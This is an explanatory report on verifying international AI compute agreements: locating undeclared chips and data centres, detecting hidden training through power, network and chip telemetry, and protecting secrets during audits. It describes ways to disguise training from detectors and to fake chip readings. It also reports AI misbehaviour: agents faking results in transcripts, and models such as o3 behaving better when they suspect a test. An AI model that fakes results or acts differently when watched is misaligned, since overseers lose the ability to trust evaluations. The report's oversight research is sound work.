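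Sales records account for the most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China in general and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, still ten times the size of a 100,000-chip site.

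Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15% of the chips. Most of the rest are probably not hidden, because Epoch AI tried to document the biggest sites from public sources and did not look for small ones.

Supplier records become more useful when someone compares them with a physical count. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The comparison showed that about 50,000 chips were missing from the count, but not where they were. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

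Electricity use can also help reveal a data centre, because data centres draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW, so a large, steady load justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that a site is an undeclared AI data centre. A 0.1 MW cluster is hard to single out because millions of medium-sized commercial customers use similar amounts of power. Grid records also miss sites that generate their own power. Investigators need the electricity company's help to see the records, and a national regulator can demand that help more easily than a foreign inspector can.

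Satellite images can reveal large data centres without anyone's cooperation, mainly by showing their cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, but the result has a physical explanation. A 10 MW site usually needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size, while a 1 MW site can use the same equipment as a hospital or hotel. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising because heat is difficult to mask, but a warm building is not necessarily a data centre. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images less robust than their six layers of verification, so they treat them as a supplement.

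In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) think the seabed is an unlikely hiding place for a large training cluster. They expect that observers are more likely to notice the construction and maintenance of such a site than its operation. Large sites on land may also be easiest to find during construction, since months of deliveries and contractors are difficult to disguise as routine activity.

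Whistleblowers can reveal undeclared chips and data centres that images miss. American securities law gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 three of them exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. A similar scheme could work for AI, but a small site has fewer staff who might report it, and some of them may not know it is undeclared.

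Site visits are better for checking a lead than for finding one, because inspectors have to know which building to enter. Inspectors can also be deceived once inside. In March 2026, American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of equipment to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes allegations that the group used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. The case has not been proved, but inspectors should still check serial numbers and confirm that a sample of the machines works, rather than just count boxes.

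### How the answer changes with size

The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each site would need to reach the EU threshold if every chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Chips at one site (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP | Prospect of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | Very good if nobody disguises it; difficult to conceal, but not impossible |
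| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | Good if nobody disguises it, mainly from satellite images; uncertain otherwise |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10 months | Poor from outside; depends on records and tips |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | Very poor; the site fits in a shipping container |

Frontier training currently needs data-centre campuses that draw hundreds of megawatts, and these are very hard to hide from inspectors. Each one needs major grid connections or its own power plant, and takes years and billions of dollars to build.

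The chance of finding a site with around 10,000 chips depends on whether its owner is hiding it. The 10 MW limit comes from a single analysis of public images, and Koopmanschap and Barten say intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that nobody has properly studied deliberate concealment, and they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Sites with a few thousand chips are the hardest to deal with. A site with 5,000 chips would draw about 5 MW, below the level at which the image classifier worked, and could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two months. That is far less compute than today's leading models use, but enough to reach the EU threshold. If an agreement depends on finding sites this small, its inspectors will need good records of who bought chips and where the chips went, because inspectors can't rely on seeing the buildings.

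The size of the smallest site inspectors must be able to find is partly a political choice. The IAEA can base its detection targets on the amount of material needed for a bomb. The critics are right that AI has no equivalent quantity, since its usefulness increases gradually. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither government based its number on seismology, and they eventually left underground tests out of the treaty. Governments could similarly disagree about whether missing a 5,000-chip site is acceptable.

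A developer's hidden cluster may be chips rented in a cloud provider's well-known data centre. Satellite images would show nothing unusual there, and anyone counting the chips would find them all in place. A right to see the provider's customer records and the developer's payments would therefore help an auditor of the developer more than a right to search buildings.

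## Can undeclared work on declared machines be found?

An auditor who has located all of a developer's chips still has to establish what the chips have been used for. An operator can change a cluster's job within minutes by loading different programs. The owner can also divide one chip among several users, as *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes, or rent it to another company.

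A finished model is easy to move as well. One with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy it in

(10^12 × 8) / 10^10 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. The copy can then run on any suitable chips while the original stays where it was.

A nuclear plant cannot change its work this fast, because its operators have to move material and alter equipment. Processing also leaves lasting traces, like the particles at Varamin, whereas a chip's working memory keeps no trace of an earlier job once new work has overwritten it.

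Inspectors at a data centre can count the chips, match their serial numbers to a register and watch the machines answer customers' questions. This confirms only what equipment is there and what it was doing during the visit. If the cluster spent the previous week training an unreported model, the remaining evidence is mostly in logs, which the operator may be able to edit, and in the model itself, which may be elsewhere. Even two hours' notice would give the operator enough time to stop an undeclared job. Baseline access therefore has to include records made while the machines were running, preferably by equipment the operator can't alter.

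| Check | What it can show | Cost | What it reveals | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler and billing records | Which jobs someone recorded, and for whom | Low, because the records already exist | Project names, customers, research priorities | In everyday business use, but not designed to resist their owner |
| Power measurements | Whether chips were probably training; only loosely, how much work they did | Meters, site access, and staff to investigate alarms | Type and timing of work | Single chips in the laboratory; whole sites only in simulation |
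| Network measurements | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared job | New or adapted hardware | Possibly code and data | Suitable devices were still a research problem in 2025 |
| Re-running samples, or "proof of training" | That a declared run took place as described | Stored snapshots and some repeated computation | Weights, code and training data | Small models |
| Reports from the chips | Type of work, if nobody has altered the readings | Almost nothing to collect; secure hardware costs more | Power, temperature, memory use and similar readings | Test jobs on up to eight chips |

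### Scheduler and billing records

The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips on a shared cluster, normally records who submitted each job, how many chips it used, and when it started and stopped. Cloud providers keep similar records to bill customers. An auditor can use the recorded chip-hours for compute accounting. Unlike a newly installed sensor, these records also cover past work.

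But a log entry proves only that someone recorded a job under a certain name, such as "small experiments", not that the name was accurate. Software can also corrupt records without anyone at the company intending it, as when OpenAI's agents faked some results in the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

Scheduler records are therefore most useful for finding accidental omissions. They become harder to falsify if the developer sends the auditor a copy every day, because any later edit won't match the auditor's copy. A cloud provider's invoice is stronger evidence because the developer did not write it.

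### Power measurements

To train a model, a chip runs it forwards on each batch of data, works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. A chip running a finished model does only the first step, so it draws current in a different pattern.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. They tested each disguise on a detector built with examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises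 and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. Adding an extra rule raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98%.

These figures may not hold for other workloads. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran two published versions of the detector on new recordings. One version classified as training every recording of a model reading prompts, which is a routine part of inference. The other rarely made this mistake but completely missed one of three hidden training runs. Differences in the recording equipment may explain part of the result.

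Kimpson's alternative is to record the declared work and flag anything that looks different, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what hidden training will look like. On one H200 running a small, 168-million-parameter model, this monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. If every chip in a fleet of 100,000 raised false alarms at this rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour and would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating anything.

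The monitor also depends on a reference recording that contains all the declared work and nothing else. If the auditor leaves out one kind of declared work, the monitor will usually raise alarms so often that someone notices. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without giving any sign of a fault. Inspectors therefore need to supervise the recording and sometimes run known training jobs to check that the monitor still reacts. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which calls for an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

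A single meter on a site's main supply would be simpler than a probe on every chip. When many chips train one model, they calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular pulse. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham developed software to follow this pulse, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

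At that rate, one meter would raise about three false alarms a day (288 × 0.01), so they combined recordings to lower the target false-alarm rate to 0.1% over a day. The best disguise they tried was still detected within a day in 87% of runs. In small experiments, it nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model.

All the power data in this study are simulated because operators keep whole-site measurements private. The method detects a regular pulse in power draw rather than training itself. Permitted fine-tuning can also produce this pulse, and equipment that smooths a site's power draw could remove it.

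### How much work a power meter can rule out

Power readings are much weaker evidence of the *amount* of work, which is what compute accounting needs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy an Nvidia A100 used for one operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the format of the numbers. An auditor who knows the total energy must allow for hidden work of up to

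(uncertainty about the declared work's energy + uncertainty about overhead) / lowest energy per hidden operation,

provided the chip has time to do it.

Even assuming the auditor knew the number format of the declared work, hidden work could in the worst case equal 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity refers to the declared format, and hidden work could use a faster one. Perhaps no real job can reach this limit, but in a demonstration, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity while matching the total energy of an honest run.

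The limit falls to 0.34 if the auditor can re-run the declared work and measure how much energy it should take. With further assumptions about the hidden job and the chip's overhead, it falls to 0.059. But both figures also require the auditor to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking it from outside is ready for use. Without that information, re-running the work hardly improves on the original limit.

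Even 0.059 would leave room for a serious violation. If the A100 result held for 100,000 H100s over 90 days, 5.9% of their peak capacity would be about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A power meter is therefore more useful for detecting training than for proving that the declared work accounts for all the computation.

### Network measurements

Network taps could show more than power meters, because the traffic between chips includes some of the data and code the chips are working with. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed both the taps and the analysis of the data they collect among the problems researchers still had to solve.

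Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network instead. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer text requests but could not efficiently join a large training run. If the 128 chips produced 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, they would need only 3.2 megabits a second. The low-communication method in the two-site DiLoCo test needed about a thousand times as much. But images and video need faster connections, and future training methods may work over slower ones. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

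### Re-running part of the work

In "proof of training", a developer saves snapshots of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings for the steps between them. It also gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each snapshot, so the developer can't substitute a different one later. The auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the calculations and checks whether they produce the next snapshot.

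This can expose a developer that claims a run used more compute than it did, perhaps to account for chips that were doing something else. If 10% of a run's segments are fabricated and the auditor checks 29, the chance of missing them all is at most

0.9^29 ≈ 4.7%.

*SciCheck* (2026) estimates that such a check takes 1 to 4 seconds of repeated computation for the small models it covers. Smaller frauds require more samples. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 3% of the work of 100,000 H100s over 90 days, and an auditor would need to check 99 segments to have a 95% chance of catching a fabrication of that size. Repeating each segment of a frontier run would also take far more hardware.

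Other tests have been small too. *OVIG* (2026) describes replaying parts of a fine-tuning run that changed 24.9 million parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. Checking a smaller share of the run reduced the overhead, but only up to a point. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) examines training that protects the privacy of people in the data. On language-model tasks, checking a sample of the steps inside a secure area of the processor added less than 15% to the running time, though 15% of a 90-day run is almost two weeks. Doing all the training inside the secure area had an overhead of 8.0 to 9.2 times.

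Re-running also requires storing snapshots of the model, and a thousand snapshots of a 500-billion-parameter model would take up at least a petabyte. The auditor also needs the weights and the training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect that rival states would need to do the re-running in a data centre both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". A private auditor might be able to use a secure room at the developer's site.

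Re-running segments tests only whether the declaration is correct, however many segments the auditor checks. It helps establish whether the declaration is complete only when the auditor combines it with compute accounting for all the chips.

### Reports from the chips

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature and memory use, among other readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, in machines with up to eight chips. Their detector identified training with 98.2% accuracy without slowing the jobs. More detailed monitoring can slow jobs greatly. They cite another system that added between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time.

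The detector wrongly flagged 3.06% of recordings without training, which matters when hidden training is rare. If 100 of 10,000 recordings contained hidden training, the detector would flag about 99 of those and 303 of the others, so about three in four alarms would be false. The detector's accuracy also fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises, which Rahman and Tajdari designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the detector.

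A more basic weakness is that the readings pass through software the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could invent readings or replay old ones, and a better detector would not prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari agree that a developer's own chips would need protected readings, signed messages and monitoring software that nobody can replace. Some chips can already attest to where a job came from and whether it is isolated from other users, but not to how the job uses the chip.

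### Jobs that are hard to see or classify

Fine-tuning adapts a finished model by training it further on a small set of examples. Using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^7 ≈ 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

Eight H100s could finish this in about 22 minutes. That is less than a ten-millionth of the computation that 100,000 H100s do in 90 days, so no realistic accounting would reveal it.

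A monitor on each chip has a better chance of finding undeclared work, but Gargiulo and Kulp, like Rahman and Tajdari, had the most trouble detecting light fine-tuning that changes only a small share of the weights. A developer may also run many permitted fine-tuning jobs, and the auditor would have to pick out the unreported one. Looking for the resulting model, by comparing the models in use with those on the register, is probably more effective.

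Heavy use of a finished model poses a different problem. Inference takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training, or two operations per parameter. If an auditor can't account for 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, which is 5% of the work of 100,000 H100s, that compute could in principle run a 100-billion-parameter model as

(1.6 × 10^25) / (2 × 10^11 × 100 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 100,000 agents,

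each writing 100 tokens a second without a break. Chips generate text much less efficiently than they train, so the real number might be 10,000. A developer could still use them to do a great deal of unreported research.

A detector that separates training from inference would correctly classify all this as inference and raise no alarm. Kimpson's monitor might miss it too, because a model writing code for the company's own researchers can look much like the same model writing code for customers. Scher and Thiergart think one promising approach is to use strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitor that site closely. This would also address how easily weights can be copied, but it would be hard to combine with selling a model through several cloud companies.

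To find undisclosed internal use, an auditor mostly needs to know who is using a model and what they have permission to do, which power meters can't show. The auditor could start by subtracting the tokens billed to customers from all the tokens the chips produced. If a company produced 10 trillion tokens in a month and billed for 7 trillion, the other 3 trillion would include free use, tests and internal work. Account records and staff interviews could then help separate these. The auditor also needs a contract or law that requires the developer to report internal use, since the EU's AI Act may not cover it.

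### Rented machines

Rented compute is easier to monitor in one respect. The provider controls the underlying machine, so a customer can't easily falsify the chip readings. Rahman and Tajdari consider rented compute separately because monitoring it requires fewer new security features than monitoring a company that owns its chips.

When a developer rents its machines, its contract with an auditor does not bind the provider that owns them. The provider may refuse to release its records or admit the auditor, particularly if other customers use the same equipment. If the developer rents through a reseller, the auditor may need consent from both the reseller and the provider.

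A developer could solve part of this by requiring, in every rental contract, that the provider give its billing records and chip readings directly to the auditor. A law that imposed the same duty on providers would also cover developers that did not want such a clause. Either arrangement would give the auditor a record of a rented chip's use that the developer did not write, though not a detailed account of what the chip was doing.

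### How soon the checks could work

There are reasons to expect usable checks within a few years. Several of the tests above needed only a clamp-on probe or readings that chips already produce. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the defender has a structural advantage, because training needs about three times as much computation per token as inference and a developer can't train without the extra work. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor for existing chips in less than two years.

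The opposing view is that the checks lag behind the systems they are meant to monitor. Scher and Thiergart also thought most of the methods they examined needed years of research. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the protected readings and trusted monitoring software needed for chip reporting did not yet exist. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips, while a frontier run uses thousands. A new chip or training method may also require new reference recordings and more testing.

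The sceptics have the better case if the aim is to catch a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that such a government could get round the technical methods until research advances substantially. An auditor of a company that mostly cooperates could start much sooner, using daily copies of scheduler logs, a site meter and re-runs of selected jobs. These checks would catch some careless omissions and make a large deception harder to sustain. A trial on a working cluster of several thousand chips, with an independent team trying to hide jobs from the auditor, would give much better evidence of the error rates than any test so far.

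## Can auditors look wider without exposing secrets?

A scheduler log that could reveal a hidden training run also lists every legitimate run, with its size, its timing and often its purpose. Chip inventories, cloud invoices and power readings have the same drawback. Developers and governments may therefore resist wider access even when they have done nothing wrong.

### The case against admitting more people

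Model weights are probably the worst thing a developer could lose. A thief can copy them in minutes over a fast connection, the developer can't recall the copy, and anyone who has it can retrain the model to drop its safeguards. A leak through an auditor could therefore cause the kind of harm that audits are meant to prevent.

In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

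Training methods and security work can leak without anyone copying a file. An evaluator who studies a model's safety filters learns how to get past them, and AI companies already fear that evaluators could carry such knowledge to a rival. Auditors can also give attackers a way in. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Salesloft, which supplies a sales chatbot, and used them to copy large amounts of its customers' data. An evaluation group with a login to a developer's systems would be a similar target.

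Every additional person adds some risk. Suppose each of 20 auditors has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a serious leak, through carelessness, bribery or a stolen password. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%.

That is a lot for a leak that nobody can reverse. But on the same assumptions, a developer that already gives 500 employees this access has a 39% chance of a leak, and the 20 auditors would raise it to only 41%. The percentages are invented, but the comparison suggests that the objection is strongest when very few employees can see the secret, or when the auditors' security is worse than the developer's.

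Governments' secrets include which data centres do military or intelligence work. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information, which would be a problem for an audit group with international staff.

### RUSI's access and risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after consulting 39 experts from developers, evaluators and other organisations. Their matrix pairs kinds of access with the threats each could enable, and rates how much the access would help. "High" means the access is a main route for an attack that would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps significantly, and "low" means it helps only a little. The table shows part of the matrix.

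| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and responses | Medium | Low | Not applicable | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | High | Medium |
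| Test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, because someone could plant a hidden fault or remove a safeguard. Ordinary queries carry some risk too, since a rival can train a copy on a model's responses. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. But anyone can buy query access to a commercially available model, so a developer gains little by denying it to an auditor.

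These ratings are expert judgements, and many of the incidents behind them did not involve an evaluator. The project had Google's support and did not consider access by regulators. The matrix also has no separate row for job logs, invoices or lists of chips, which is a bigger limitation for anyone looking for undeclared activity. The closest row is computing infrastructure, where Hurel and colleagues warn that unauthorised access is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. An auditor could avoid much of this risk by receiving copies of the records instead of a login to the machines.

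### Detection and spying

Access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses. According to Daley, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Andrew Coe use this conflict to explain why arms control is rare. A government needs to see enough of a rival's activities to confirm compliance, but what it sees could help it in a later crisis or war. The conflict is worst when satellites and other remote monitoring are not enough and inspectors must enter sites used for both permitted and forbidden work.

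To check whether a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips a large AI cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they were. Daley points out that the answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading developer organises its most valuable work.

He argues that better analysis helps both detection and spying. Suppose a developer releases only its weekly total of chip-hours. A rival could combine the totals with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also keep the data and analyse them again in five years, so a government deciding what to release today has to allow for methods that do not exist yet.

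A government that fears such inferences may release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Its rival may then demand more access, which renews that fear. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make an agreement harder to reach.

This is plausible, but Daley does not measure how strong the effect is, and he accepts that remote sensors can keep inspectors out of sensitive buildings. The argument also applies less to a company that auditors inspect under national law. The company worries mainly about competitors, and a court can punish an auditor who leaks information to them, whereas a government has no comparable remedy against another government's analysts.

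Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system's technology and rules should separate the fact the inspector needs from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. An inspector's promise to ignore secrets would not be enough. Daley wants designers to test how much information leaks when someone queries the system repeatedly or combines the results with other data. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls the idea that monitoring of frontier compute could be filterable against a hostile state conjecture.

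Filterability can conflict with an auditor's need for secrecy. A developer that could see every record an auditor opened might work out what the auditor suspected. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do too little to protect both sides' private information, especially the evaluator's. As a compromise, the developer could check immediately what kinds of data leave the building but not learn which records the auditor opened until the audit ends.

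### How deeply does an auditor need to see?

Developers would have less to fear if auditors received only the access they needed. In experiments with small auditing networks, Goyal and colleagues measured whether more data or computing power could replace deeper access. The answer differed between their three tasks.

The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two categories, treated two groups of people. The auditing networks did this for 1,650 small classifiers trained for the experiment. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger auditing networks reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the network was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, which an auditor can see without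 deeper access.

Extra data could not make up for limited access when the auditing networks had to detect a developer swapping one response for another. Goyal and colleagues scored the networks on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks that saw only the final predictions of the 1,500 classifiers in this test scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to some of the internal layers added more.

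The third task was detecting lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Access to one internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal access, the auditing networks averaged 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with one layer and only 100 transcripts. With one layer and all 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. More transcripts could fully make up for missing internal access on only one of the four models, Mistral.

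Deeper access was less helpful when the lies were unfamiliar. Goyal and colleagues trained the detectors on lies the models told under instruction, then tested them on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew something. The average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind of lie, more access made the results worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned details specific to the original lies.

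These results support choosing the depth of access for each question. If a law required full access for every audit, developers would have to expose more than some audits could use. But query access alone would make others almost worthless. The classifiers were small and artificial, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models.

Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective in the model, while a team that could only query it through an API did not. This is evidence for deeper access, but one game can't show whether the weights, the data or the players' skill made the difference.

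Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for such access because some models recognise tests and behave better during them. When researchers removed passages from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model in which it suspected a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Models can also recognise a test without writing this down. Anthropic examined the internals of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

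Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to see a model's full reasoning and its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing a response. It also asks for versions with fewer safeguards, permission to fine-tune models, and any tools the developer uses to make a model less aware of being in a test. Apollo has an interest in this because evaluating models is its business, but the o3 results are good evidence that tests from outside can make a model look safer than it is.

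Little of this requires a developer to hand over the weights. The o3 experiment needed only a way to edit the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators use some tools for examining a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

All these experiments start with a model the auditor already has, so they can help check what a developer reports about that model, but not whether it has reported every model. An auditor searching for an unreported run needs access to different secrets, such as information about chips, jobs and dates, and seldom needs any model's weights. The risk that someone might steal the weights is therefore a weak reason for a developer to refuse such a search.

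### Testing the protections on one request

Suppose an auditor asks a developer to show that no other large training run took place last month. The developer has 100,000 H100 chips and has declared three runs. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, so a fourth run at the EU's 10^25 threshold would use about a tenth of that. The auditor needs a complete list of clusters, a record of what each one ran and when, and a way to check that the jobs match their descriptions in the record. The developer wants to keep its research plans, its customers' names and the size of each run private.

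The simplest protection is to have the auditor read the records in a room at the developer's offices and take away only notes both sides have agreed on. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean rooms", often digital ones, to examine each other's confidential records.

A reading room suits this request well. The auditor can compare the scheduler log with invoices and power readings, notice that one cluster was busy during a week with no declared jobs, and ask for more right away. But the auditor will remember the size and timing of the declared runs. The developer also decides which records to put in the room, so the auditor still needs to bring some from outside suppliers. Redaction, which the 2026 agreements use, protects secrets from the public but not from the auditor.

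Splitting the audit team limits how much any one person learns. One group could count the chips and calculate that they provided 72 million chip-hours during the month. Another could add up the chip-hours used by the jobs in the log and get 64 million, without knowing how many chips the company owns. A lead auditor would see only the two totals and the gap of 8 million chip-hours, which is enough for a run of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

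Explaining the gap is difficult because it means comparing detailed records that the split was supposed to keep apart. A hidden run may show up only as a mismatch between two records, such as a job labelled as inference on chips whose power use looks like training. Once the totals disagree, it would make more sense to let a small team see everything and bar its members from working for a competitor for some time after. Brundage and colleagues mention a version of this from mergers, the "clean team", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

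Secure enclaves could compare the records without showing them to anyone. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's operator and issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running. Two parties can agree on a program, supply their private data, and receive only its output.

Google DeepMind announced a trial of this approach in August 2026. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in an enclave. OpenMined, a non-profit, made the software that coordinated the tests, and its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts or responses. Google's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac,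 Messing and Lum, 2026) emphasises a different benefit: a developer that never sees the questions can't train its model to answer them.

AVERI's test was an advance on an earlier trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The earlier trial used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own, so neither side had a secret at risk. But AVERI's test was still small. It ran on a single H100 chip in Google's own cloud, according to *Double Blind Evals* (2026). The weights of a 500-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, would fill the memory of at least 13 such chips, and *Attestable Audits* (2025) listed the lack of multi-chip support as one of the limits of enclaves at the time.

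Size matters much less for a search through records. If a month's log had a million entries of a thousand bytes each, it would be only a gigabyte. The nearest precedent may be a demonstration in EleutherAI's *third party evals*, in which outsiders could query a private training dataset without seeing it. A similar program could compare the developer's job log with a supplier's chip records and report only the unexplained chip-hours. The enclave's signed statement would show that the agreed program had run, but not that the log was accurate or that the developer had supplied all of it.

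A developer that wants to release only a yes or no could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The auditor would learn whether the records contain an undeclared run above 10^25 FLOP, but not the size of the declared ones. As with an enclave, the answer could be wrong if the records were inaccurate or incomplete.

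Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the auditor can keep asking. Suppose the auditor could choose any size and ask whether the largest run exceeded it. Each answer would halve the remaining range, so ten answers would locate the run's size to within about a thousandth of the original range (1/2^10). To prevent this, the auditor and the developer would need to fix the question and the schedule in advance. A yes or no also makes it hard to follow up, because it doesn't show the auditor which cluster to examine.

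Combining the protections would probably work better than using any one alone. Each month, a program in an enclave could compare the developer's logs with outside records and report only whether the unexplained chip-hours exceeded an agreed limit. In most months, the developer would reveal almost nothing else. If the limit were exceeded, a small team could examine the records for the affected clusters in a reading room. Like managed access in nuclear inspections, this would limit what inspectors see while still letting them answer their question.

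The August trial tested a model, so it provides little evidence about how well this would work on records. A trial using a month of a developer's real logs, with a few hidden jobs for the auditors to find, would need far less hardware than running a frontier model in an enclave.

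## What should open the wider layer, and what follows a refusal

A monthly check could trigger wider access if unexplained chip-hours exceed an agreed limit. An auditor could also act on a formal accusation, a report from an employee or a random draw. None of these triggers achieves much if the developer can refuse the auditor's visit with few consequences.

### Four triggers

A formal accusation can give auditors information they cannot collect themselves. A government may have satellite images, and a chip supplier may notice that a customer has ordered far more chips than it admits to owning. Accusers who must sign a complaint and give reasons also have some incentive to check it first. But a public accusation is risky for the accuser, which may be why no state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Among AI developers, the most likely accuser is a competitor,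 who might mainly want to delay a rival or expose its secrets. An auditor or regulator could reduce both problems by taking complaints in confidence, checking them against its own records, and deciding in its own name whether to act.

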